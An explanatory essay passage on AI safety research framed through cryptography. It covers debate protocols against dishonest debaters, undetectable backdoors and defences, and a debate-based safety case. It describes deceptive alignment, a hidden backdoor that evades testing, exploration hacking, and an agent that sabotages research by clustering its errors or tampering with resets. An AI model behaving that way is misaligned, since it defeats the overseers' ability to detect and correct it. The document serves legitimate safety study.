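where η is a small number that we can choose. An Alice who is wrong on 20 per cent of questions thus gets at most 80 per cent of the honest payoff, plus η. Bob needs more computation than Alice, by a factor that grows with 2^(3q) and 1/η². With ten subclaims per round, 2^(3q) is already about a billion, so Alice must split her argument into a few subclaims at a time.

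The proof constructs this Bob by repeated correction, as Dwork and colleagues do for outcome indistinguishability, with Alice's strategy as the distinguisher. Each correction requires the true answers, so nobody can carry out the procedure. The proof shows that a fairly small Bob exists, but training would have to find him. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. Alice has to commit to her strategy first because Bob's depends on it.

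In an earlier preprint, the stability condition concerned conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim taken separately, as above.

### Checking at random

The July version says that an average-case guarantee is probably necessary. A few months later, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proved a guarantee for each individual question, for the same class of stable arguments. Alice again splits her claim into subclaims and answers each. Bob computes ρ from the structure of the argument and her answers. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on it.

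If Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support her but the majority is against her, at least 17 of the 66 claims are false, so Bob has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26 per cent, of finding a false one by picking at random. In general, Bob can calculate how often to pick each subclaim so that his chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ. Over d rounds, he catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever Alice's strategy and computing power. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that probability is at least 1/64, so over 293 debates he has at least a 99 per cent chance of catching a lie. Checking every final claim would mean examining 99³, or about 970,000, of them.

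Bob now needs to know only how the subclaims support the conclusion, and nothing else about the subject. But an honest Alice has to be right about every subclaim that Bob might pick. A real model that was wrong on 1 per cent of the final claims would lose at least one of the 293 debates about 95 per cent of the time, even if its original answer was correct. The judge could allow for some losses, but this honest Alice would lose 1 per cent of debates, and the theorem guarantees only that a liar would lose at least 1.6 per cent.

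Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better while human judgement remains a black box. A judge who asks m questions can tell a true claim from a false one with an advantage (the difference between the probabilities of accepting each) of at most m/ρᵈ, even if the judge sees the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help. If an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be true, 100 questions give an advantage of at most 0.1. Within the model, this confirms Barnes and Christiano's suspicion about long, fragile arguments.

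### How much power to allow

The four versions make these assumptions:

| Version | Honest debater | Dishonest debater | Arguments that can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Unlimited computing power | Unlimited computing power | Any with polynomially many moves |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Polynomial time | Unlimited computing power | Those short enough to write out |
| Prover-estimator debate | Alice can answer every subclaim; Bob computes somewhat more than Alice | Alice belongs to a chosen class; Bob is unlimited | Stable ones |
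| Random checking | Alice can answer every subclaim; Bob analyses the argument's structure | Unlimited computing power | Stable ones |

Debate protocols can handle a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power, unless it may also use any argument it likes against an honest debater with limited power. That adversary is too strong, because the bound by Li and colleagues then rules out any guarantee that requires much less work than checking the argument in full. The later protocols restrict which arguments the dishonest debater can use, but the same restriction applies to the honest debater. This can exclude mathematical proofs, which usually fail if any step is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical subclaims and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

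The assumed adversary can also be too weak. The original rules would look safe if we assumed that dishonest debaters never find obfuscated arguments, but the people in Barnes and Christiano's experiments did find them. A soundness proof that relied on this assumption would not cover the debaters worth worrying about. Prover-estimator debate has a milder form of this risk, since its soundness theorem does not cover an Alice more capable than the class Bob was trained for.

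Cryptographers can often achieve much more by assuming that the adversary has limited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) points out that if security is needed only against polynomial-time provers, protocols going back to Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali can verify any NP statement with very little computation. But these protocols need an explicit procedure for checking a proof, and nobody has one for human judgement.

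### One debater or two

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note that several famous theorems about what a single prover can demonstrate to a weak verifier become false once the computation consults a black-box oracle. They restore efficient verification by making two provers compete, but they assume that one of the two is honest. *How to Avoid Debate* drops this assumption and studies a single prover for such computations. According to Li and colleagues, single-prover protocols work here if the result survives errors in a small fraction of the oracle's answers, or if the oracle has a special algebraic structure. The first condition is closely related to stability, so fragile arguments remain a problem with one prover too.

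Experiments offer some support for having two debaters. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several that compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. When the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than in debates. With human consultants, judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

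The judge matters as well. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a result that complicates plans to save human time by letting weaker models judge. Its debaters were assigned a side and told never to concede, so their dishonesty came from an instruction. They may have argued less cunningly than models trained for a long time to win.

### A strategic opponent or an unlucky training outcome

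A dishonest debater might be trying to deceive its overseers, or it might have picked up bad habits by accident in training. The soundness conditions cover both cases because they concern a debater's strategy, not its motives. Shlegeris's objection to worst-case assumptions, that gradient descent doesn't search for harmful models, has less force here because debate training rewards whatever convinces the judge. If obfuscated arguments win debates, training is likely to find them even if no model set out to deceive anyone.

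Assuming an honest debater is harder to justify. Users of an encryption scheme run the algorithm its designer gave them, but both debaters are trained networks, so a winning honest strategy is useful only if training finds it. Irving and colleagues worried that models might learn to be honest, forget how to answer lies, and then lose to a chance lie. In prover-estimator debate, Bob must keep adapting to the current Alice, so the 2025 paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Even if training succeeds, Alice gets a small share of questions wrong. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, the same honest strategy works against every opponent. They expect this to make training more stable, but they report no experiments. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on supervising powerful models should centre on learning, instead of only asking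 whether a winning strategy exists.

All these definitions also cover only one kind of misbehaviour, arguing for a wrong answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) considers a debater that is honest about the question but pursues another aim, such as using the transcript to disclose information it should keep private.

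## Backdoor defence as an indistinguishability game

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The model works normally on almost every input, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) adapted the encryption game to ask whether the buyer of a trained model could tell that it has a backdoor.

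In one example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out how to change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. It then sells this service to applicants. The bank can check the model on past applications, but a random sample will almost never include one the company has altered.

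### What "undetectable" means

The definition starts with an honest training algorithm, Train, and adds two algorithms called Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor produces a model and a secret key. Activate uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ that the model classifies differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell models made by Backdoor from models made by Train. Choi and Wu (2026), in *Lecture 16*, a set of notes from the MIT course, write this as a condition on every polynomial-time distinguisher A:

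|Pr[A = 1 on an honest model] − Pr[A = 1 on a backdoored model]| is negligible

In the black-box version, A can only submit inputs and see the model's outputs. In the white-box version, A also gets the weights and the training data.

This is the encryption game with two models in place of two messages, except that the honest client is now the distinguisher and the attacker is hiding something. A backdoored model that meets the definition must be about as accurate as an honest one, since otherwise the client could tell them apart by measuring accuracy.

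An undetectable backdoor would also prevent any efficient test from certifying that a model is robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that the model gets them wrong. Suppose a training method always produced models without adversarial examples. If that method had an undetectable backdoor, no efficient test could distinguish its models from backdoored ones in which every input has an adversarial example.

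Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues claimed black-box undetectable backdoors for any classifier, and white-box ones for two particular training methods, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

### The defender's game

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) gave the defender an easier task than deciding whether a model contains a backdoor. The defender receives one input and has to decide whether it is the trigger, as a monitoring system might do each time someone uses the model. The game concerns a class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees of a certain size.

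1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. The trigger x\* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on x\*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f\* with x\*. The defender sees the function's full description and can draw more random inputs.
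5. The defender accepts or rejects. It wins if it accepts f or rejects f\*, and also if the attacker's f\* broke the rule in step 3.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. In the encryption game, the scheme is secure if the guesser does little better than chance. Here the guesser is the defender, and we want it to be right nearly every time.

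A small class of functions shows why the trigger has to be random and why the attacker must choose f first. Suppose the inputs are the 1,024 ten-bit strings, and each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one of them. The attacker picks the f that outputs 1 only on some input a. The random trigger is almost certainly a different input, on which f outputs 0, so f\* has to be the function that outputs 1 only on the trigger. The two functions differ on two of the 1,024 inputs, which we assume ε allows. The defender can reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input. This causes a false alarm with probability 1/1,024 and misses the backdoor only if the trigger is a, which is equally unlikely. The defender therefore wins about 99.9 per cent of the time.

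If the attacker sees the trigger before choosing f, it can let f be the function that answers 1 only on the trigger, and let f\* be another function picked at random from the class. Whether the defender receives f or f\*, it sees what looks like a random function and an unrelated random input, so it can do little better than guess. The attacker has removed an existing backdoor instead of inserting one. According to Christiano and colleagues, an attacker who could choose the trigger would also win too easily.

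### Which functions can be defended

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The class in the example has VC dimension 1, because none of its functions outputs 1 on more than one input. For a class with VC dimension d, the best defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to d × ε, up to a maximum of 1/2. Defence is therefore reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

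The defender does this by learning. It draws a random sample of inputs, small enough to probably miss every input where the attacker changed the output, and labels them with the function it was given. From these labels it predicts the original function's output on the suspect input. It repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote differs from the given function's output. If ε is about 1/d or larger, the attacker can use a distribution concentrated on d inputs for which the class allows every pattern of outputs, and change the output on one of them. The defender then can't predict the original output on that input from the outputs on the others.

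This strategy takes exponential time. A polynomial-time defender can use the same idea if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can find a nearly correct function from random labelled examples. But some classes that aren't efficiently learnable can still be defended. Christiano and colleagues construct one from random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f\* close enough to f. They admit that this example is somewhat contrived.

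Decision trees are a more natural case. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random strings of 60 bits, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and the backdoor may change the answer on at most one input in a trillion. The defender follows the suspect input to its leaf and rejects the input if the path has 20 or more steps.

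A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 20 with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. With at most 1,000 leaves, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 0.1 per cent. The trigger's paths through the original and backdoored trees end in different answers, so the trees disagree on every input that follows both paths. If the paths had 39 or fewer steps in total, more than one input in a trillion would follow both, so they must have at least 40. Since the trigger is random, its path through the original tree almost certainly has fewer than 20 steps. Its path through the backdoored tree must then have more than 20, and the defender rejects.

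This defence evaluates the tree only once and does not use its answers on other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it relies on how the function reached its answer. They have few other examples of mechanistic defences. For Boolean formulas, a defender might look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs, but Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every combination at every gate is fairly common. The defender might have to rewrite the formula to make the backdoor visible.

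Efficient defence is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites circuits so that, if two circuits of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which one a rewritten version came from. Under these assumptions, the attacker needs to change the answer on only one input, and no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than a coin toss. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win, because ε is so small. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether polynomial-time defenders can handle shallow circuits, which are believed to be hard to learn.

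### A model that waits for its moment

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI learns to cooperate when it sees signs of being in training and to stop when those signs are missing. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f\* is the deceptive one, the distribution is the training data, and the trigger is an input on which f\* misbehaves. Checking inputs one at a time makes sense here because developers can monitor a model while people use it.

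The main weakness of the analogy is that the game's trigger is random. In training, no one picks a random input and then builds a model to misbehave on it. A deceptive model's trigger would come from its architecture and training data. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes the resulting dilemma, in which an unconstrained adversary always wins but any particular constraint may be unrealistic. The game also treats training as an attacker, which Shlegeris cautioned against, so a class that can't be defended might still be safe in practice.

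A successful defence may also fail to carry over to real training. The learning strategy trains new functions on the suspect function's answers. If ordinary training produced the deceptive model, retraining on similar data might produce the same deception. Christiano and colleagues therefore have more hope for mechanistic defences. A method that could identify how a model detects that it is in training would not depend on where the trigger came from.

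The negative result for circuits also has limited relevance. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, though it could well produce networks that are hard to understand in a looser sense. Developers would also have the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in the game lacks. A defender who knew the secret used to build the backdoored circuit could easily find the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying games that give the defender more information of this kind.

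*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) restricts the attacker instead. The attacker can influence the model only through the labels of randomly drawn training examples, which mark certain inputs as triggers. If training on these examples installs the backdoor, the training procedure has learned the rule for recognising triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot install a backdoor whose rule is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender succeeded or failed together.

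This argument is simple and seems sound, but it assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers. Someone worried about deceptive alignment usually has none, because the model has not yet misbehaved. The result also does not cover attackers who edit the weights, control the randomness of training or tailor the training inputs to the secret rule.

### The dispute over white-box backdoors

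In an October 2025 talk, Aaronson said that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa had recently pointed out technical issues with the 2022 paper. It had seemed to answer, for two training methods, whether white-box undetectable backdoors exist for classifiers. Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the paper, listed this as an open question in *Cryptography and AI*, a set of slides from late 2025, and thanked Christ and Gunn for highlighting it.

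Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa explain the objection in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). They object that the 2022 paper did not analyse whether people without the key could find adversarial examples as good as those the key provides. They don't dispute that the backdoored models look like honest ones. For one of the two white-box constructions, they say that people without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples, an observation they credit to Christ and Gunn.

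A backdoor can meet the definition of undetectability even when nobody has planted anything. Suppose that honest models already have adversarial examples that anyone can find with a standard search. Let Backdoor be the same algorithm as Train, let the key be blank, and let Activate run the search. The "backdoored" models are then identical to honest ones, so the backdoor is perfectly undetectable. The definition has the same kind of gap as the early definition of a cipher, which sending the message unchanged satisfied.

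The gap matters because adversarial examples are common. Choi and Wu give one reason to expect them. If inputs are random strings of n bits and a classifier is wrong on even 1 per cent of them, then almost every input can be turned into a misclassified one by flipping on the order of √n bits, though this doesn't show how to find the right bits. The existence of adversarial examples is therefore no evidence of a backdoor.

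Vaikuntanathan's slides add the missing requirement, which he calls power asymmetry. Whatever the key lets someone do should be hard to do without it. The 2022 paper had a related condition, non-replicability, which means that someone who has seen altered inputs still can't alter a new one. But the paper treated this as a separate property and proved it for the black-box construction. The dispute does not overturn the black-box theorem, which the MIT course still taught in 2026.

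Bogdanov and colleagues turn the missing requirement into a number called backdoor strength. They apply it to a different attack, which finds two different inputs that the model maps to unusually similar outputs. The strength is

(smallest output distance an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest output distance that results from using the key)

If outsiders can't get two outputs closer than 0.5, while the key always brings them within 0.001, the strength is 500. A value above 1 means the key gives its holder power that outsiders lack. Bogdanov and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a large class of deep networks can have white-box backdoors with very high strength. Even a distinguisher with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of telling that the network has a backdoor, though the chance is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. The bound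 on this chance depends on how much the first layer compresses its input. If that layer turns a million numbers into a hundred, the bound is about 1 per cent, ignoring logarithmic factors.

This result doesn't settle the original question about classifiers, where the attacker wants a small change to the input to produce a different answer. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan still put a question mark after "White Box Undetectable Backdoors" in their February 2026 slides. Two months later, the same course presented one of the 2022 white-box constructions as a way to find distant inputs with the same output. *Lecture 17* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes on a lecture by Vafa, defines undetectable backdoors with this reversed goal. For a classifier with only two answers, the goal is easy to reach without a key because many distant inputs get the same answer, so the strength requirement is needed here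 too.

### Removal without detection

Aaronson points out that an undetectable backdoor may still be removable. He was thinking of a useful backdoor, a hidden shutdown command that a dangerous AI might disable. But being able to remove a backdoor would help the bank. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a client can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding out whether there was one. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

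The method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. As a toy example, suppose the correct answer for an input x is 3x modulo 100, and a model gives this answer on 90 per cent of inputs. An attacker has made it wrong on 27. To get the answer for 27, the client draws a random number, say 60, and asks the model about 87 (27 + 60) and 60. The model answers 61 and 80. Subtracting 80 from 61 modulo 100 gives 81, which is the correct answer for 27.

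The client never asks about 27. Each number it asks about is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, so the model has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong on each, and both answers are right at least 80 per cent of the time. If the client repeats this with 21 random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of an error is at most about 0.1 per cent. The attacker can't prevent this without making the model wrong on many more inputs, which the client would notice when measuring its accuracy.

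An earlier defence, randomised smoothing, instead runs the model on inputs close to the suspect one and combines the outputs. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's outputs throughout the neighbourhood of the target input, which hardly affects overall accuracy.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define success by comparing the cleaned model with a "canonical" distribution of clean models, which can be generated without the suspect model. Whatever model the client receives, the cleaned model must be accurate on average and essentially the same as one drawn from the canonical distribution. In the strictest version of the definition, even an observer with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the distribution of cleaned models from the canonical one. A looser version for numerical predictions allows each prediction to differ by a small amount. The attacker's choices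 should make almost no difference to the result, as in a simulation-based definition.

This is a weaker goal than recovering the original function's exact answer, which the defender in the 2024 game effectively has to do. The two approaches also give the attacker different powers:

| | Backdoor defence game | Removal without detection |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the true function and the distribution | The attacker | Nature |
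| Who chooses the input to be checked | Chance | The attacker |
| What the defender can see of the model | Its full description | Only its outputs |
| What the defender must do | Tell whether the model's answer was altered | Give an answer that doesn't depend on the tampering |

The guarantees hold only if the correct answers follow a simple pattern, but they require nothing of the suspect model that the client can't check. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can produce an entire clean model when the correct labels are close to a function dominated by a few simple periodic patterns, such as a shallow decision tree or a rule that depends on only a few inputs. When the labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial, they can clean individual answers, which can take much less computation. They also prove that no method works for every distribution. Some of their methods need the client's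 own correctly labelled examples, and cleaning is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model.

It is unclear whether these methods will ever work on large models, because nobody knows whether the right answers to the questions people ask language models have the required structure. In his slides, Vaikuntanathan asks whether one can remove a backdoor without detecting it and answers "(Maybe) YES!". He also mentions recent findings that language models' predictions have a surprisingly simple algebraic structure. These findings may be a starting point, but they are far from a method for removing backdoors.

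Even when a backdoor is successfully removed, the model can still make mistakes. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud-detection model that is right 90 per cent of the time. Its developer secretly sells tax evaders small changes to their returns that get them approved. After cleaning, the model would still miss some fraud, but the developer could no longer choose which evaders it missed.

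## Negligible error and the debate safety case

A tax authority can accept a model that misses some fraud. Cryptographers want an adversary's chance of breaking a cipher to be so small that nobody will ever see it happen. Developers who want to rely on an AI system's honesty have to decide which standard they need and whether they can show that the system meets it.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company might argue that debate training has made a slightly superhuman research agent safe to use. Its authors are researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment, a definition UK AISI takes from a Ministry of Defence standard. Buhl and colleagues call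 theirs a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they wrote it partly to find out what is missing.

### The chain of claims

In the sketch, an AI company uses the agent for its own AI research. The agent works in an offline datacentre for, say, 12 hours on a question that would take people one to two weeks. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre. The main worry is sabotage, such as a paper with faked results. The company trains the agent by debate beforehand and continues this training while the agent works. The argument has four main claims:

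1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers at most a fraction ε′ of the time.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a somewhat higher limit ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

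Claim 2 provides what Buhl and colleagues call an asymptotic guarantee, an argument that a model which performs well enough in training must be approximately aligned. Because people can't check the agent's answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare them with those of M, an imaginary computation that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and shows each line of argument to a simulated human judge. They assume that M is nearly always right, and want a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers. M is in effect the ideal specification, so debate will reproduce M's mistakes. For instance, a debater might use a word in two senses in different parts of an argument, and judges who each see only one part wouldn't notice.

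"Asymptotic" here refers to where training ends up, whereas in cryptography it refers to what happens as the security parameter grows. The guarantee does not cover a network that has stopped short of equilibrium, so claim 1 has to connect the theorem to the company's actual network. A proof can show that suitable debaters exist, and a plateau in rewards suggests that training has settled, but possibly in the wrong place. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training won't reinforce them. One test they propose is to freeze one debater, train its opponent further, and see whether the frozen debater's reward falls. They don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, which they call a major gap.

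Claim 3 relies on continued training. The company puts every answer and action to a debate and regularly retrains the agent on the results. This corrects errors only after the agent has made them, so claim 4 requires a setting in which a few errors do little damage.

### Settings that tolerate errors

Buhl and colleagues take the idea of a low-stakes setting from Christiano. Let h be the most harm that one decision can do, and k the number of decisions between one retraining and the next. The setting is low-stakes if h × k is small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training signal, the total loss over T decisions grows no faster than hk√T, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. Debate gives an imperfect signal, and the bound becomes, apart from constant factors,

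hk√T + hε′T

The second term never shrinks relative to the number of decisions. It represents the errors that debate fails to correct, so more training of the same kind doesn't remove it.

Whether 1 in 10,000 is a good error rate depends on how many decisions a model makes and how much harm one bad decision can do. At 100 million decisions a day, a model with this rate makes 10,000 errors a day, about one every nine seconds. If the rate were 1/2^128, the chance of guessing a 128-bit key in one try, the average wait for an error would be about 10^28 years.

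If each error costs £10 to put right, the 10,000 daily errors cost £100,000, or a tenth of a penny per decision, and the company can weigh this against the benefits. If a single error can cause a catastrophe, the average harm per decision is a poor guide, because nobody can retrain the model and carry on afterwards. The company has to keep the chance of one such error low over the whole deployment. To keep that chance below 1 per cent for a year, the company needs a catastrophic error rate below about 1 in 3.7 trillion decisions.

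Nobody can establish such a rate by testing. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. A company therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. For 1 in 3.7 trillion, it needs 11 trillion tests, as many as the decisions the model would make in 300 years. Even then, the test cases must resemble real use, and the model must not behave better when it detects a test. A bound of 1/2^128 would take about 10^39 tests, so cryptographers rely on reductions instead.

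Buhl and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing a setting in which one error isn't enough to sabotage a paper. They assume that sabotage takes at least Z bad actions and, pessimistically, that every error does as much harm as it can. For example, suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, ε is 1 in 10,000, and Z is 10. The agent makes one error per run on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about 1 in 9 million. With Z = 34, the chance of sabotage falls below 1/2^128, so Z works much like a security parameter.

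But a deceptive agent would not make its errors independently, and a limit on the average error rate doesn't stop it from concentrating them in a few runs. It could be flawless in nine runs and make ten bad moves in the tenth, and its average would still be 1 in 10,000. It would then sabotage one run in ten, and raising Z to 34 would only reduce this to one in 34. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from spreading an attack over several runs, but it doesn't stop errors from clustering within one. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same model.

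Claims 3 and 4 fail in a high-stakes setting. Buhl and colleagues hope debating possible actions before the agent takes one could partly repair the argument, but they are far from confident. They also think early systems might do important alignment research under low-stakes conditions, in which case the sketch would be useful even if it never covered the most dangerous systems.

### Looking for a security parameter

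Lengthening a key from 128 to 256 bits doubles the number of bits to store, but multiplies the number of keys an attacker may have to try by 2^128. If attackers' computers become a thousand times faster, ten more bits cancel the gain. A comparable parameter for AI would have to reduce errors quickly as it increases, with modest extra work and without strengthening the adversary equally.

Model size doesn't obviously do this, because the same model plays both sides of the debate. A larger model may be better at both finding flaws and hiding them. In the published proof for prover-estimator debate, the defender's computation even grows faster than the attacker's. The estimator's extra computation grows with 1/η², where η is the slack in the soundness bound. This term is 100 million for η = 1/10,000 and 2^256, or about 10^77, for η = 1/2^128. A better proof might reduce these figures, but it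 would have to reduce them enormously.

More training might bring the debaters closer to equilibrium, but no theorem shows how fast a real network's errors would fall. If doubling the training compute halved the error rate, which is a fairly generous assumption, a developer would need about 3 × 10^34 times as much compute to get from an error rate of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2^128. The extra training might also make the model better at deception.

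Longer debates let a judge deal with larger arguments, but they weaken the guarantee. In the random-checking protocol, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie shrinks with every extra round.

Repeating the debate looks more promising. Repetition worked in the test for squares and non-squares because the verifier tossed new coins each time, which made every round independent. Buhl and colleagues propose something similar for the finished paper. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper n times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

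Repeating debates works only against errors that vary from one debate to the next. Suppose each debate misses about 10 per cent of false papers at random, but one false paper in a thousand exploits a bias shared by all the judges. After ten debates, random error lets through only one false paper in 10 billion, but the paper that exploits the bias still passes, however many debates are run. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris of UK AISI found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit systematic biases in judges. Repetition also increases the number of sound papers rejected. If each debate wrongly rejects a sound paper 1 per cent of the time, only about 28 per cent of sound papers survive 128 debates.

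### Proofs and real key sizes

Cryptographic proofs don't always provide useful numbers either. A bound of 2^1000/2ⁿ on an attacker's advantage is negligible, but it gives no security guarantee for keys of 1,000 bits or fewer.

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have criticised their own field on these grounds for years. *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004) argued that the theorem-proof style of mathematics has limited relevance to the security of public-key systems and often misleads people. Their later survey, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), gives many examples, including the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which produces random-looking bits by repeatedly squaring a number modulo N. An asymptotic theorem shows that one can safely take about log log N bits from each squaring, and people read this as 9 bits for a 768-bit N. When Koblitz and Menezes put those values into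 one of the exact bounds, it guaranteed security only against adversaries whose running time was below a huge negative number.

The trouble often comes from the reduction, because using an attack to solve the hard problem may take much longer than the attack itself or succeed less often. Koblitz and Menezes call the combined loss the tightness gap. With a gap of 2^40, the proof shows only that breaking the scheme is at least 1/2^40 times as hard as solving the problem. They cite an analysis of a central theorem in lattice-based cryptography that found a gap of 2^504 for reasonable parameters. There may be an attack that exploits a large gap, but the gap doesn't show that the scheme is weak, since someone may find a better proof.

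Mihir Bellare and Rogaway had already proposed a remedy, now usually called concrete security. Bellare and Rogaway (1996), in *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures*, stated how much time an attacker has, how many signatures it may see, and how likely it then is to succeed. Suppose a forger can see 2^30 signatures and compute 2^60 hashes (short fingerprints of messages). For an earlier scheme of theirs, the proof multiplies the chance of breaking RSA by about 2^60, so a chance of 1/2^61 becomes a forgery chance of up to 1/2. They designed a new scheme whose proof keeps the chance close to 1/2^61. To get the same guarantee from the earlier scheme, a user would need a 3,447-bit modulus instead of a 1,024-bit one. Signing time grows roughly with the cube of the length, so each signature would take about 38 times as long. (Both proofs treat the hash function as perfectly random.)

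Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, explains that practitioners need to know how many steps of computation a scheme can withstand and how long its key should be, and that words like "polynomial" and "negligible" hardly tell them. He gives a bound for CBC MAC, a method of attaching a tag to a message so that the receiver can detect tampering. An attacker who has seen q tagged messages of n blocks each can forge a new tag with probability at most

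δ + (3q²n² + 1)/2^l

where l is the length of a block in bits and δ measures the weakness of the underlying cipher. With 64-bit blocks and a million messages of 16 blocks each, the second term is about 1 in 24,000. With 16 million messages it is about 1 per cent, so a user can see when to change the key. With 128-bit blocks, it would be below 1 in 10^21. Rogaway, in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, calls the old association of provable security with asymptotic analysis outdated.

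Concrete figures can also be wrong. In 2006 Bellare published a proof for a related method and concluded that the method was safe for up to about 2^44 (18 trillion) queries when used with the hash function MD5. Koblitz and Menezes found that the proof guaranteed at most 2^22, or about 4 million. The reduction used a pair of messages that must exist but that nobody knows how to find. The proof therefore holds only if the hash function resists attacks that use this kind of information, and those attacks are much stronger than the ones Bellare had considered.

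### Whether AI can have concrete security

Debate theorists already have part of what Bellare and Rogaway asked for. The bounds for prover-estimator debate and random checking contain explicit quantities, and a company could calculate the chance of Z bad actions from a measured error rate and an assumption about how errors cluster.

Finding trustworthy numbers to put into the formulas is much harder. RSA users can estimate how hard their problem is because many people have spent decades on the same task, factoring large numbers. The debate safety case assumes that one particular network has come close to equilibrium with one particular set of judges. Outsiders have had little chance to study that network, and researchers will have to check the assumption again for the next model. Freezing one debater and training the other produces a number, but it shows only that one attempt to find a better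 strategy failed.

The objection to Bellare's 2006 proof has a counterpart here. The soundness proof for prover-estimator debate relies on an estimator that nobody can construct by the proof's method, so a company would have to show separately that training had found one. The company could measure human error by comparing judges' answers with known ones in mathematics, but Buhl and colleagues warn that this measurement may not hold for questions whose answers nobody can check.

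Concrete security therefore seems possible for AI only in a limited form. A company could state its error rate, its confidence in that rate, and every assumption behind it. This might justify claiming an error rate such as 1 in 10,000, which may be enough if serious harm requires many independent errors. The company could not justify a rate as low as 1 in 3.7 trillion, because the debate safety case has no equivalent of the hard mathematical problems that cryptography relies on.

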